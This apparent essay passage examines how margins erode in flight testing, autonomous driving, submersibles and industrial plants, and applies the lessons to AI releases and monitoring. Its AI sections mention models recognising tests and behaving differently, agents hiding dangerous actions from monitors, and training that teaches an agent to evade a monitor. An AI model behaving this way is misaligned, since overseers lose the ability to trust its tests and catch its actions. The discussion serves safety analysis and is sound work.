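The FAA's *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, calls for freedom from flutter up to 15 percent beyond the design dive speed, the highest speed the aircraft is designed for. If an aircraft is free from flutter only up to 420 knots, its design dive speed can be at most about 365 knots. US rules from the mid-1940s used a margin of 20 percent, which would have limited it to 350 knots. Flight tests don't cover the extra 15 percent, so engineers have to use calculations or wind-tunnel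 tests to show that the aircraft is free from flutter in that range.

The estimate of 420 knots is sensitive to small measurement errors. If the first and last measurements were each wrong by half a percentage point, the true values could be 6.5, 5 and 3.5 percent, which would put flutter at 387 knots, or 5.5, 5 and 4.5 percent, which would put it at 520.

The next test, at 360 knots, checks the line's prediction of 3 percent. Suppose the engineers measure 2.2 percent instead. A line through the last two points reaches zero at about 384 knots, so the 15 percent margin now allows only 334 knots. The team should stop, even though the pilot has just flown faster than that without any trouble.

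Even a line that fits every damping measurement can mislead, because damping sometimes falls suddenly. Two vibrations that were harmless separately can begin to reinforce each other as the speed rises. Kehoe warns that an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots and calls it questionable to extrapolate damping to the next test speed. The most dangerous moment is the acceleration between test speeds, when engineers watch the sensors but don't yet have a new damping estimate.

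Experience with extrapolation is mixed. On a KC-135 tanker, the damping fell gradually and the team stopped in time. For an F-16 carrying missiles and fuel tanks, a straight-line extrapolation closely predicted the start of a limited oscillation. *Flight flutter testing using pulse techniques*, a 1958 paper by Stringham and Lenk, includes one case where extrapolation predicted flutter and another where no valid extrapolation was possible. NASA later developed a "flutterometer", which, according to Tech Briefs, adds a prediction from a mathematical model before each new step because damping trends are unreliable. The US rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires tests to show that damping doesn't fall rapidly near the highest test speed.

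Engineers can also move the limit itself. Grauer, Reich and colleagues (2023) report that NASA's experimental X-56A flew beyond its flutter speed while a control system suppressed the vibration. Above that speed, the aircraft's safety depends on the control system.

### How this differs from drift

A test team declares each step before taking it, so nobody can later treat 360 knots as a speed the aircraft has always flown. The team also writes down what it expects to measure. The flight at 360 knots was uneventful, but the measurements didn't match the prediction, so it still counts against going faster. The team increases the speed only if the measurements give positive evidence that the next speed is safe.

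In drift, people often treat an uneventful outcome as enough reason to take the next step. A predicted limit protects them only if they stop when it is exceeded. NASA had predicted a maximum for O-ring erosion, but after a ring exceeded it in 1985, Mulloy waived the resulting launch constraint six times.

### The Gulfstream G650

The crash of a Gulfstream G650 on April 2, 2011, shows that a formal test programme can drift too. The crew was practising a take-off in the business jet at Roswell, New Mexico, with one engine at idle. The jet rolled to the right as it left the ground, hit the runway with its wingtip and caught fire. Both pilots and two test engineers died.

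A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, if it meets the air at too steep an angle. The angle at which it stalls is smaller near the ground than at altitude. Gulfstream's engineers first expected a reduction of 2 degrees and later revised that to 1.6, but analysis after the crash found it was about 3. The NTSB's *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012), the official US accident report, describes two earlier stalls of the same wing.

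In November 2010 the aircraft rolled 8 degrees just after lift-off. The test team decided that the pilot had raised the nose too far, and repeated the test immediately. The pilot later showed colleagues data from the flight, but nobody considered whether the wing had stalled at a lower angle of attack than predicted.

On March 7, 2011, Gulfstream raised the angle of attack at which the stall warning would activate, because warnings were interrupting the tests. A week later the aircraft rolled 8 degrees again. The pilots at first suspected a stall. The lead test engineer and one of the pilots then looked at the data and ruled out a stall because the angle had stayed 1.5 degrees below the predicted stall, even though the roll was evidence that the prediction was wrong. They instead blamed a sideways disturbance, made worse because a system was switched off.

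Gulfstream expected the wing to stall at 13.1 degrees in the conditions of the final flight. Raising the stall warning from 11.6 to 12.3 degrees appeared to cut the margin from 1.5 degrees to 0.8. The wing actually stalled at about 11.2 degrees, so the warning would have come too late even at the old setting.

Another prediction was failing. Gulfstream had promised that the jet could take off from a 6,000-foot runway, which required a low speed at a height of 35 feet. On the day of the crash, all 11 completed take-offs exceeded the target speed, by 4 to 12 knots. The team tried to solve this by changing how the pilot raised the nose, with shorter and shorter pauses at the intended angle of 9 degrees. After the crash, Gulfstream recalculated the target speed for the final test and raised it from 135 to 150 knots.

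The lead engineer had given the team a stopping rule, which was to abandon a take-off if the nose reached 11 degrees. But the instructions for each test omitted this limit, and nobody had specified how long after lift-off it applied. Two runs before the crash, the nose reached 11 degrees about half a second after lift-off. Nobody on the ground had the job of stopping the test. An engineer there remarked that the angle was a little high, and the pilot explained that they were trying to keep the speed down.

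Gulfstream had declared its steps and made predictions that could fail. When they failed, the team continued with explanations it had not tested. The NTSB quotes a US Navy manual under which, after an unexpected result, "evaluation stops until the results are analyzed and explained". A team in a hurry can satisfy this rule with a convenient explanation, so the explanation should be tested too. For example, if a sideways disturbance caused the second roll, a calculation of the forces on the aircraft should have reproduced the roll without assuming a stall. The NTSB found that the data from the earlier flights were good enough to reveal the real stall angle.

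These clues are easier to see in hindsight, but Gulfstream had carefully analysed similar rolls in two earlier aircraft programmes. In one, the wingtip had hit the runway, and in the other, the aircraft had landed hard. The G650's earlier rolls did no damage, which may be why they got less attention. The NTSB also blamed schedule pressure and weak oversight. Gulfstream accepted full responsibility for the accident but denied that schedule pressure had contributed.

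### Waymo on the freeway

A driverless car also has an operating envelope, usually called its operating domain, which covers the roads and conditions in which it may drive itself. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, started on city streets. It tried freeway rides with employees before opening them to the public in November 2025. A year later it offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

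On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame and the department also cited an incident involving highway patrol vehicles. Despite the headline, the order covered only California. The department called the repeated entries into work zones an imminent hazard. These entries had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps taken after similar incidents in May. The ban will remain until Waymo demonstrates an effective fix.

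Waymo complied with the ban on its cars using California freeways and voluntarily paused freeway rides in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance. This was its second freeway halt of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

The company says that nobody was hurt, and its own analyses have found far fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. But an average over all roads is weak evidence of safety in a new part of the domain. Suppose human drivers have injury crashes at the same rate per mile on freeways and other roads, and the cars drove 5 percent of their miles on freeways, where they were no safer than people. If the cars had 84 percent fewer injury crashes than people on other roads, the average reduction would still be about 80 percent.

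The company's analyses count crashes, whereas the regulator was responding to a car among road workers, a hazard that had not yet led to a crash. Both accounts can be accurate, but the regulator had the better reason for its decision, because the problem had returned, which was evidence that the earlier fix had failed.

Showing that a new fix works could take a lot of driving. If the cars used to enter one in every 500 closures, and Waymo wants 95 percent confidence that the rate is now below one in 5,000, the cars have to encounter about 15,000 closures without entering any. Some of that evidence can come from tests with a person on board, and Waymo said its testing with trained specialists would continue, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

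### Releasing AI models in stages

AI companies also extend access in steps. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and looked for misuse between releases. It released the largest after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Today a company might give a new model to its own staff, then to selected outside testers, and finally to the public.

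A lack of strong evidence of misuse is weaker assurance than evidence of safety. Barkett and colleagues argue that each more capable generation of models needs its own positive evidence of safety, independent of how well earlier generations behaved in use. They want companies to treat past deployments as "precedent rather than proof" and, before each release, to write down a plausible chain of decisions that could end in failure.

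The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose a test detects a dangerous ability 60 percent of the time. A company that stops only when it finds danger will release four in ten dangerous models, and all of them if it skips the test. A company that requires evidence of safety must check how accurate the test is before relying on a clean result, and it can't release a model it hasn't tested.

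There are good objections to a strict requirement to prove safety first. Nobody can show that a general-purpose model is safe in every possible use, so the requirement might block every release or teach companies to accept weak arguments as proof. Delay can also cause harm. If Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on freeways, banning them there leaves some passengers in more dangerous cars.

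Flight testing suggests a more practical standard of requiring evidence only about the next step. For example, before giving a model to ten times as many users, a company could predict at most one serious failure per 10,000 conversations and check the first 100,000. It would expect at most ten failures and could agree in advance to stop if it found 16. If the true rate is at the predicted maximum, there is about a 5 percent chance of stopping unnecessarily. If it is twice as high, there is about an 84 percent chance of stopping. This works only for failures that are frequent enough to count and mild enough to tolerate while counting. Catastrophic failures have to be ruled out another way.

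### What AI testing lacks

Most importantly, AI testers lack a physical prediction of where the limit lies. Before the first flight, flutter engineers can calculate the speed at which flutter should begin, because they have equations for how air, stiffness and mass interact. AI developers can predict fairly well how a larger model's average error in predicting text will fall, but they have no equation for the point at which the model could escape their control. They can still predict test scores or failure rates and treat a wrong prediction as a reason to stop, but correct predictions don't tell them how far away the limit is.

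A flutter test also changes mainly one thing, the aircraft's speed, which the pilot can reduce within seconds. A new AI model may have different abilities, tools and users all at once. The company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but once it has published the weights, it can't get them back.

The closest counterpart to shaking an aircraft is to have testers try hard to make a model misbehave. But the testers have no good measure of whether they tried hard enough. Engineers on the B-58 bomber found that they needed to shake it at least three to four times as hard as ordinary turbulence did, and they could measure both the shaking and the turbulence. Unlike an aircraft, a language model can also sometimes recognise a test, and may behave differently as a result.

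Choosing a margin is also hard without a predicted limit. Anthropic tried something like aviation's 15 percent margin with its sixfold safety buffer, but could not justify the figure and dropped it.

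## Measuring the distance to the limit

Crews on flutter test flights can stop in time because they measure damping during the flights. Operators of other systems also need measurements that change well before the limit, but much of what they usually count changes too late. The accident rate, for example, is a lagging indicator because it changes only after harm has occurred. Operators can act on a leading indicator, which changes before an accident.

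### Four tiers of warning

The oil and chemical industries use both kinds of indicator. API's *Recommended Practice 754* (2021), a standard from the American Petroleum Institute, sorts them into four tiers. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), a companion guide from an association of chemical engineers, explains how to use them:

| Tier | What it covers | Example |
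|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences | A fire that costs the company $100,000 or more |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A fire that costs between $2,500 and $100,000 |
| 3 | Near misses and challenges to safety systems | An automatic shutdown stops a reactor from overheating |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management | An audit finds that operators skip a check |

Tiers 1 and 2 are mainly lagging indicators and are suitable for public reporting. Tiers 3 and 4 are for use inside each facility, and CCPS does not sharply distinguish between them.

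Serious accidents are too rare for a single plant to track its risk by counting them. Suppose a plant averages one Tier 1 event every two years, and its risk then doubles. The chance of a year without such an event falls only from 61 to 37 percent, so the managers could easily see no change. If the plant also averages 50 Tier 3 events a year and these double too, the managers should see about 25 in the first three months instead of 12 or 13.

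Small events show how close a large accident is only if both have the same causes. CCPS doesn't count a fall from a ladder unless a chemical release caused it, because preventing falls does little to prevent explosions. An investigation of BP's Grangemouth refinery warned that companies that concentrate on personal injury rates may feel safer than they are.

### From an assumption to a response

Collecting more metrics doesn't solve the problem. Just before the loss of *Columbia*, the shuttle programme was collecting 600 a month, and none of them helped to predict the accident. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) suggests choosing measurements by identifying the assumptions that the system's safety depends on. A leading indicator is then a sign that one of these assumptions is weakening.

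For example, after *Columbia* NASA set up an independent technical authority, which had to approve any exception to the technical requirements. Leveson follows one assumption behind it through to a response:

1. The assumption is that the authority will independently assess the safety of engineers' decisions.
2. The assumption could fail if reviews take so long that engineers start to work around the authority.
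3. The measurement is the time each review takes, and a named person has to collect it.
4. If the time rises significantly, managers find out why and change the organisation to bring it down.

The last step requires a threshold set in advance. If reviews normally take 10 days, NASA could agree to act when the monthly average passes 15. The delay would probably show up before many engineers had begun to avoid the process, which makes it a leading indicator.

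Leveson applies the same method to equipment. The designers of TCAS, a system that warns airline pilots of a possible collision, assumed that for 20 years after 1990 there would be no more than 24 aircraft within 5 nautical miles. Someone therefore has to monitor traffic density and have engineers recalculate the system's settings if the assumption stops being true.

Leveson also wants engineers to ask whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, rather than how likely it is to fail. Estimated probabilities have been badly wrong. Boeing expected a certain battery failure on its 787 once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000. But almost any assumption could fail, so this approach can produce a very long list. The list for NASA's authority had 250 risks, though Leveson reports that most did not need continual measurement.

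Evidence that the method works is limited. Researchers who tried a related method at a drinking-water plant found 43 warning signs. The staff already used only six of them, and the plant adopted 14. The method therefore finds signs that experienced staff have missed, but nobody has shown that these signs precede accidents more reliably than others.

### Alarms that add up small changes

An alarm can fail even when the distance to the limit is measured well. Suppose a system starts with a margin of 1 and each change uses up 0.05. An alarm that sounds only when a single change exceeds 0.1 will never sound, and the margin will be gone after 20 changes. An alarm that sounds when total movement reaches 0.5 will sound at the tenth change, with half the margin left. If the organisation would make another twelve changes before it could stop, that is too late, and it should set the alarm lower.

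Real measurements also fluctuate, so an alarm on the total may go off by chance. A weighted running average reduces this problem by combining the latest reading with earlier ones:

new average = 0.2 × latest reading + 0.8 × old average

In the weighted average, the latest reading has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, the one before that 0.128, and so on. If single readings have a random scatter of 0.1, the average has a scatter of about 0.033. To avoid false alarms, engineers might set the alarm at three times the scatter, which is 0.3 for single readings and 0.1 for the average. If the system then moves by 0.15, a single reading will exceed 0.3 only about one time in 15, but the average should pass 0.1 after about five readings.

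The average has to be compared with a fixed reference point. Some monitoring software instead compares each new reading with the recent average, to adapt to changing conditions. If the system moves by 0.05 per reading, that average follows it, staying within 0.25 of it. An alarm set at 0.3 would stay silent all the way to the limit, unless a random fluctuation triggered it.

People can also change the point at which an alarm sounds. When the owners of the pesticide plant at Bhopal turned off the refrigeration for a toxic chemical, someone raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match. According to Leveson, this removed any chance of an early warning from rising temperatures. The plant released the chemical in 1984, in one of the worst industrial accidents in history.

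### Slower recovery near a tipping point

All these alarms require some idea of where the limit is. Critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances, may give a warning even when nobody knows where the limit is. It occurs in certain systems as they approach a tipping point, a threshold beyond which they change abruptly to a different state.

Suppose a disturbance shrinks in proportion to e^(−*kt*), where *t* is the time in days and *k* is the recovery rate. If *k* is 1, half of the disturbance is gone in about 17 hours. If *k* falls to 0.1, that takes about a week. The correlation between readings a day apart, e^(−*k*), then rises from 0.37 to 0.90. New disturbances also arrive before the old ones have faded, so the variance of the readings grows tenfold. An observer can track the correlation and the variance without deliberately disturbing the system.

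The falling damping in a flutter test is an example of slower recovery. In a 2011 paper, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues reported similar warning signals in a whole lake. They gradually added predatory fish to the lake, in Michigan, and detected the signals more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

False alarms are common because other things can produce the same signals. If disturbances become about three times as large, the variance also increases tenfold, even if the system recovers as fast as ever. Disturbances that last longer raise the correlation. A system may also slow down before a gradual, harmless change. The hindsight problem applies here too. In 2012 the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed that researchers who study only collapsed systems can find apparent warnings even in collapses that happened by chance.

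Some failures give no such warning. In the corroding plant, the temperature returns to its setting just as quickly when the vessel wall is thin, because the cooling does not depend on the wall. A large enough shock can also push a system past its tipping point while it still recovers quickly from small ones. Fast drift can leave too little time to measure the slowing, since estimating a recovery time of a week takes many weeks of readings. Critical slowing down is therefore worth looking for when engineers understand how the system recovers and have reason to expect a tipping point, but its absence is not evidence of safety.

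### An observer for software

A measured margin also does not show which way the system is moving. Krasnovsky built an observer that records how far a software system has moved from a reference state, which way it is moving now, and which limit it would reach first if it kept going.

He tested it on retries in a demonstration online shop. When one part of the software calls another and gets no answer, it can try again. This often helps, but every retry adds work. In eight recorded runs, the number of permitted attempts rose from two to three, and 667 calls succeeded on the third attempt. An engineer who looked only at those calls would have approved the change.

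In two of the runs, the shop's catalogue service reached the same state, with 100 first attempts and 20 retries. Retries made up 16.67 percent of all attempts, well below the limit of 50 percent. But the share had just fallen to 16.67 percent in one run and had just risen to it in the other. A dashboard that displayed only the current share would not have shown this difference.

Krasnovsky then lowered the limit from 50 to 20 percent for the run in which retries were rising. The software's behaviour was unchanged, but the calculated distance to the limit fell from 1.394 to 0.193. These distances are based on the logarithms of ratios. With 0.2 retries for each first attempt, the ratio could rise fivefold, to 1, before reaching the 50 percent limit, but only by a quarter, to 0.25, before reaching the 20 percent limit. The observer recorded that the limit had moved and the software had not,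 which is like distinguishing a vessel that has corroded from one that has become hotter.

Much of the benefit came from keeping the list of components up to date. Engineers split, replaced and merged components during the runs. An observer that kept using the original list made 48 wrong decisions about whether the software was within its limits, while two observers with updated lists made none. One of those two used ordinary percentages, so the more complicated geometry gave no advantage in this test.

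The geometry did seem to help in a separate experiment, in which processor time gradually shifted among 11 components. Krasnovsky compared weighted running averages of log-ratios with those of ordinary shares in 250 paired tests. Both methods detected every shift. The log-ratio version was earlier in 207 tests, tied in 40 and later in three, and was about 50 seconds faster on average. It also gave nine false alarms on runs without a shift, against six for ordinary shares. When a stricter threshold made the false alarms equal, its lead fell to about 39 seconds.

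The limits on retries were administrative, and Krasnovsky never tied them to a real failure of the service. Nobody knows whether the shop would have slowed down or crashed at 50 percent, 20 percent or some other level. The distance also doesn't show how fast the software will move or whether it will keep going the same way, so it isn't a forecast. The 207 earlier detections were early relative to another detector, not to an accident. Krasnovsky also cites a study of a different system in which earlier intervention had no clear effect on how long the service missed its performance targets.

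### The *Titan*'s hull

An early warning prevents an accident only if someone interprets it correctly and acts on it. The submersible *Titan* imploded on June 18, 2023, on its way to the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing all five people on board. Its hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium ends, an unusual design for such depths. The owner, OceanGate, did not know how many dives the hull could survive, and relied on sensor readings to decide when to stop diving.

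Titan's monitoring system had eight acoustic sensors, which counted "hits", the sounds of tiny cracks forming. According to the NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), 30 hits in one dive triggered a yellow warning and 50 a red one, at which the pilot was supposed to abort. The count restarted from zero on every dive, so ten dives with 25 hits each would have produced 250 hits without a warning.

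Hits at the surface did not count either. On July 15, 2022, after the *Titan* surfaced from dive 80, people inside it and on a small boat nearby heard a loud bang. The NTSB concluded that layers of the hull had probably separated. Other sensors measured how much the hull deformed under pressure, and their readings shifted after dive 80 (U.S. Coast Guard, 2025). OceanGate had the data, but its analysis was flawed, and it did not realise it should retire the hull immediately. The *Titan* dived three more times that month, twice to the depth of the *Titanic*, and later imploded on dive 88.

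OceanGate had no reliable way to convert the acoustic readings into a distance to the limit. It based its warning levels on an earlier hull that had already cracked and on small test models, and assumed that the new hull would gradually come to sound like them. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* notes that OceanGate had never tested whether the acoustic system would give enough time to surface, and that the system did not work as intended on the last dive.

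The hull's strength was uncertain too. A stress analysis predicted that the carbon-fibre cylinder would implode at about 7,500 metres, but a one-third scale model failed at 2,800 metres. OceanGate stopped the test of a second model at 2,500 metres because the monitoring data showed it was about to fail, so the sensors could be useful when people acted on them. The company then changed how it made the cylinder and tested the full-size hull to a simulated depth of 4,200 metres. That was deeper than the *Titanic*, but the test did not show how many dives the hull would survive.

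The Canadian investigators think damage probably accumulated with each dive, so a running total of hits would have been a more sensible measure than a separate count for each dive. OceanGate would still have needed to break several similar hulls to learn what total was dangerous.

### Close encounters near Reagan airport

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. In an urgent report that March, the NTSB counted earlier encounters there between helicopters and commercial aircraft. Between October 2021 and December 2024, the airport had 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings. In 15,214 cases, about 13 a day, a helicopter and a commercial aircraft came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 cases, about two a month, they came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200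 feet vertically.

The larger number is a poor measure of danger because pilots near the airport often stayed apart by watching each other, which made many of these encounters routine. The 85 closest ones are more worrying. The map alone was also reason to act, since a helicopter at its maximum permitted height of 200 feet could pass only about 75 feet below an airliner descending to one of the runways.

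The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had access to the data the NTSB used. In January 2026 the NTSB included the FAA's failure to regularly review its helicopter routes and the available data in the probable cause of the collision. A rule for when to act could have helped, such as requiring a review of the route after any month with two or more of the closest encounters. At the rate the NTSB found, any given month had about a 64 percent chance of meeting that threshold.

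Such a rule is easy to choose after an accident. To find out whether it is practical, the FAA could apply it to past data from every busy airport and count the reviews it would have triggered. If most airports would have needed a review every month, reviewers would soon treat the reviews as a formality.

### Monitoring deployed AI

AI companies are still working out what to measure. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, collects problems from three workshops and 87 papers. Participants asked how to establish a baseline for an AI system's performance and how large a deviation should trigger a review. They did not agree on how often to check or who should act on the results. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was when monitoring found an anomaly, the same gap as at Reagan airport.

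Other problems are specific to AI. A thermometer can give a plant's temperature at once, but checking whether a model's answer was correct may take a long time or cost too much. A model's users also change their habits as they get used to it, so the risk can grow even if the model stays the same. Once a company has published a model's weights, it may not know who is using the model. The report lists experts' concerns and doesn't test any solutions.

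The hardest problem is that nobody knows where the safety boundary is, so a developer can't measure the margin to it. A developer can measure how far the system has moved from a reference point and how close it is to a declared limit. Leveson's method adds a third measure, the distance to the point where an assumption fails.

Suppose a company's safety case assumes that its monitor catches at least 90 percent of an AI agent's dangerous actions. Every month, testers secretly plant 500 harmless imitations of such actions in the agent's output. The monitor catches 97 percent of them in the first month, 95 percent in the second and 92 percent in the third. With 500 tests, the last figure has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, so the true rate may already be below 90 percent. The company should have decided in advance that if the measured rate fell to, say, 94 percent, a person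 would have to approve risky actions until engineers had repaired the monitor.

This measures the distance to a broken assumption, not to a catastrophe. The monitor's catch rate might fall to 80 percent without any harm, or harm might come in a way the safety case left out. Real dangerous actions may also be harder to catch than the planted ones, especially if the agent tries to hide them. Even so, the company would learn that one of its protections was weakening while it could still respond.

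### When an indicator becomes a target

Participants in the NIST workshops also raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measurement to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. Suppose a plant's near misses double from 20 to 40 a month, and its managers start to receive bonuses for low counts. If the share that workers report falls from 80 to 40 percent, the official count stays at 16.

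A count can also fall because its definition changes. In 2021 API and CCPS moved outdoor spills of strong acids and bases from Tier 1 to Tier 2, and removed spills of moderate ones from Tier 2. They had a reasonable argument, since such spills tend to do less damage than releases of toxic or flammable material. But CCPS points out that the change may reduce the number of reported events without reducing the amount of acid spilled. Anyone comparing the years before and after the change should count both under the same definition.

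NASA's indicator has a similar weakness. If managers tell reviewers to finish within 10 days, the reviewers can meet the target by approving requests without reading them properly. NASA could check for this by having someone else repeat a random sample of the reviews. If the second reviewer rejects more and more requests that the first approved, faster reviews are a bad sign.

The pressure on an AI system can be much stronger, because training can optimize directly against the indicator. If developers train an agent until the monitor stops flagging its actions, the agent may have become safer, or it may have learned to do the same things in ways the monitor misses. The planted tests can't show which happened if they resemble the behaviour the agent learned to avoid. The company therefore needs a second set of tests that nobody uses for training or for choosing which version to release, and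 it has to replace them once developers start adjusting the agent to pass them.

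## Deciding which local adjustments to stop and which to keep

An indicator can show that people no longer follow a procedure, but someone still has to judge whether they should go back to it. Some departures are dangerous, while others keep the work going or make it safer. Banning all of them would sacrifice these benefits, just as freezing a self-modifying AI agent would give up its gains on ordinary tasks.

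### The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel explains most of these departures as a trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness. People have limited time and effort, and whatever they use to prepare for a task is no longer available for doing it. They tend to be thorough when safety or quality matters most, and efficient when output matters most. They can't maximise both, but a task needs a minimum of each to succeed.

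A driver leaving for work makes this trade-off by checking the mirrors but not the tyres. Skipping the tyres saves two minutes and causes no trouble until one is flat. Suppose a control-room operator gets 500 alarms a year from a pump, of which ten are due to real faults. A full inspection takes two hours, while checking the flow reading takes five minutes and catches nine real faults in ten. By relying on the flow reading, the operator saves about 960 hours a year and misses one real fault. Managers will consider the operator efficient, but if the missed fault starts a fire, investigators may call the same practice careless.

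Hollnagel's *The ETTO Principle* rejects the assumption that successes and failures have different origins. *Failures and ETTO* (Vinson, 2006) relays Hollnagel's conclusion that people sometimes fail because conditions vary, and that no single component explains success or failure. This is a central claim of resilience engineering, a branch of safety research that studies how people adapt to keep systems working. *Safety II professionals*, by Provan, Woods and colleagues, contrasts centralised control with "guided adaptability" as ways of managing safety.

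Working to rule is good evidence that people need to adapt. If civil servants can bring an office to a halt by following every instruction, the instructions must leave out something that the work requires. Rasmussen explained that people write each instruction for one task in isolation, but workers usually have several tasks going at once, and the writer can't foresee all the local conditions. Researchers have repeatedly found operators modifying instructions even in nuclear power plants, where procedures are unusually strict. Strikers may pick the most obstructive reading of each rule, so a strike can exaggerate the problem. A strike also doesn't show that any particular shortcut is safe.

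Adaptation matters most when a system nears its limits. Surfing Complexity explains that Rasmussen focuses on how pressure for output moves work toward the boundary, while David Woods is more concerned with how that pressure changes a system's behaviour there. The pressure makes systems brittle, so they perform badly as they approach the limit of what they can handle. Woods calls the opposite quality "graceful extensibility", the ability to extend that limit when the system is about to reach it. A hospital might do this by reopening a closed ward and calling in off-duty staff when its beds fill up. It can't do so if it has sold the ward and cut the staff to save money.

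### The Black Hawk shootdown

Adjustments that work well separately can fail when groups have to rely on each other. On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The helicopters were carrying allied officers and Kurdish representatives through a no-fly zone that protected the Kurds. The weather was clear, and controllers on an AWACS, an aircraft with powerful radar, were responsible for both flights.

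Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, describe several local arrangements that had seemed reasonable:

- Fighters were supposed to search the zone before other allied aircraft entered. The helicopters went to a town just inside it so often that they had an official exception, but nobody told the fighter pilots.
- The helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios, so they stayed on the frequency for flights outside the zone. The commander understood this to be a safety measure. But the fighter pilots' orders to switch off anti-jamming when talking to certain aircraft did not list Black Hawks.
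- One AWACS controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone, and another handled those inside it. Crews didn't hand helicopters over to the second controller, probably because helicopters usually stayed near the border and two handovers for a short visit seemed inefficient.

On that day the helicopters flew deep into the zone. The first controller thought they were still near the border, and the second didn't know about them. The fighter pilots had heard repeatedly that there would be no friendly helicopters in the area. The lead pilot made one pass, mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and fired without waiting for the other pilot to confirm what they were.

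Scott Snook, a retired Army colonel who wrote a book about the shootdown, calls the underlying process practical drift. ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules* summarises its four stages. Planners write rules for units that depend closely on one another. At first people follow the rules, even though the units mostly work separately. Then each unit replaces the rules that don't suit its tasks with its own habits but assumes the other units still follow the original rules. Finally, an unusual event makes the units depend on one another again, and that assumption turns out to be wrong. Snook also warns that tighter rules leave room for more drift, so managers who respond to a disaster by tightening everything may start the cycle again.

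Practical drift fits the controllers better than the fighter pilots. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a congressional audit of the investigations, points out that the pilots were required to report any unidentified aircraft to a mission commander on the AWACS and did not. A representative of the accident board thought such reports might not have been common practice, in which case the pilots' failure to report would also be drift. But about a week earlier, a senior officer had repeated the requirement after F-15 pilots initially ignored an order to break off an intercept. Officials blamed a lack of discipline. Because the pilots had been reminded of the rule so recently, their failure to follow it was no longer a habit that nobody had noticed.

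### Leveson's objections to Safety-II

Hollnagel contrasts the traditional approach, which he calls Safety-I and which aims for as few things as possible to go wrong, with his own Safety-II, which aims for as many as possible to go right. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, considers Safety-I a straw man. Hollnagel says ordinary safety work assumes that designers can foresee everything, but in 40 years in the field Leveson has met no engineer who believes this. Leveson also calls Safety-II "a giant step backward" because it focuses almost entirely on operators, when resilience has to be built into the whole system.

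A second objection is that "goes right" is too vague. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) describes a chemical plant that meets its daily quota while polluting its surroundings. Meeting the quota does not make the plant safer. Success also makes people overconfident, so studying it can strengthen a false belief that a practice is safe. Leveson would rather remove the need for people to adapt. If a hospital's tubes for oxygen, medicine and food have connectors that fit only the correct line, nobody has to notice a wrong connection in time. Variation in how people work then matters for safety only when it crosses the boundary of safe operation, and designers should try to keep the system safe even when it does.

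There is also little direct evidence that Safety-II works. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, criticises the approach for lacking field studies with experimental evidence.

Resilience engineers reply that no design is ever complete. They argue, according to the blog post *safe by design* (2020), that people have to fill the gaps and that investigators tend to notice only the occasions when this goes badly. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that Hollnagel also describes Safety-I and Safety-II as complementary and credits Safety-I with great success in reducing risk. That answers the worry that he wants to abandon ordinary safety engineering, but it doesn't make "goes right" more precise. *Debates and politics in safety science* (Haavik, 2021) records a further criticism that Safety-II turns back into Safety-I once someone defines the boundaries of success.

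Leveson has the better argument about evidence, since the AWACS crews' habit had also worked until the helicopters flew further than usual. But the resilience engineers are right that better design will not remove every gap. The two sides are closer in practice than their language suggests. In the Black Hawk analysis, Leveson and colleagues want commanders to check that local adaptation hasn't moved operations beyond safe limits, but they don't call for an end to it.

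### Why added margin tends to disappear

People can stay within safe limits more easily if they know where the limits are. Rasmussen wanted boundaries to be visible and people to have opportunities to learn to cope near them, as pilots do when they practise recovering from a stall in a simulator. Rasmussen thought that working close to a known boundary could be safer than imposing a large margin, because people tend to adapt until they have used up the margin.

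Suppose new tyres shorten a car's braking distance on a wet road from 40 metres to 30 at the same speed. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a driver who goes 15 percent faster needs 40 metres again. The car also has a third more energy if it hits something before the driver brakes. Rasmussen warned that people who adapt to an improvement in this way may end up less safe than before if it leaves less room for recovery or makes the loss of control more abrupt.

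Psychologists call such behaviour risk compensation. The best-known study followed a Munich taxi fleet in the 1980s in which some cars had anti-lock brakes. Over three years, those taxis had about as many accidents as the others. Observers who rode as passengers, without knowing which brakes a taxi had, found that drivers with anti-lock brakes cornered more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. But these were professional drivers at one company, who had reasons to hurry and knew which brakes they had.

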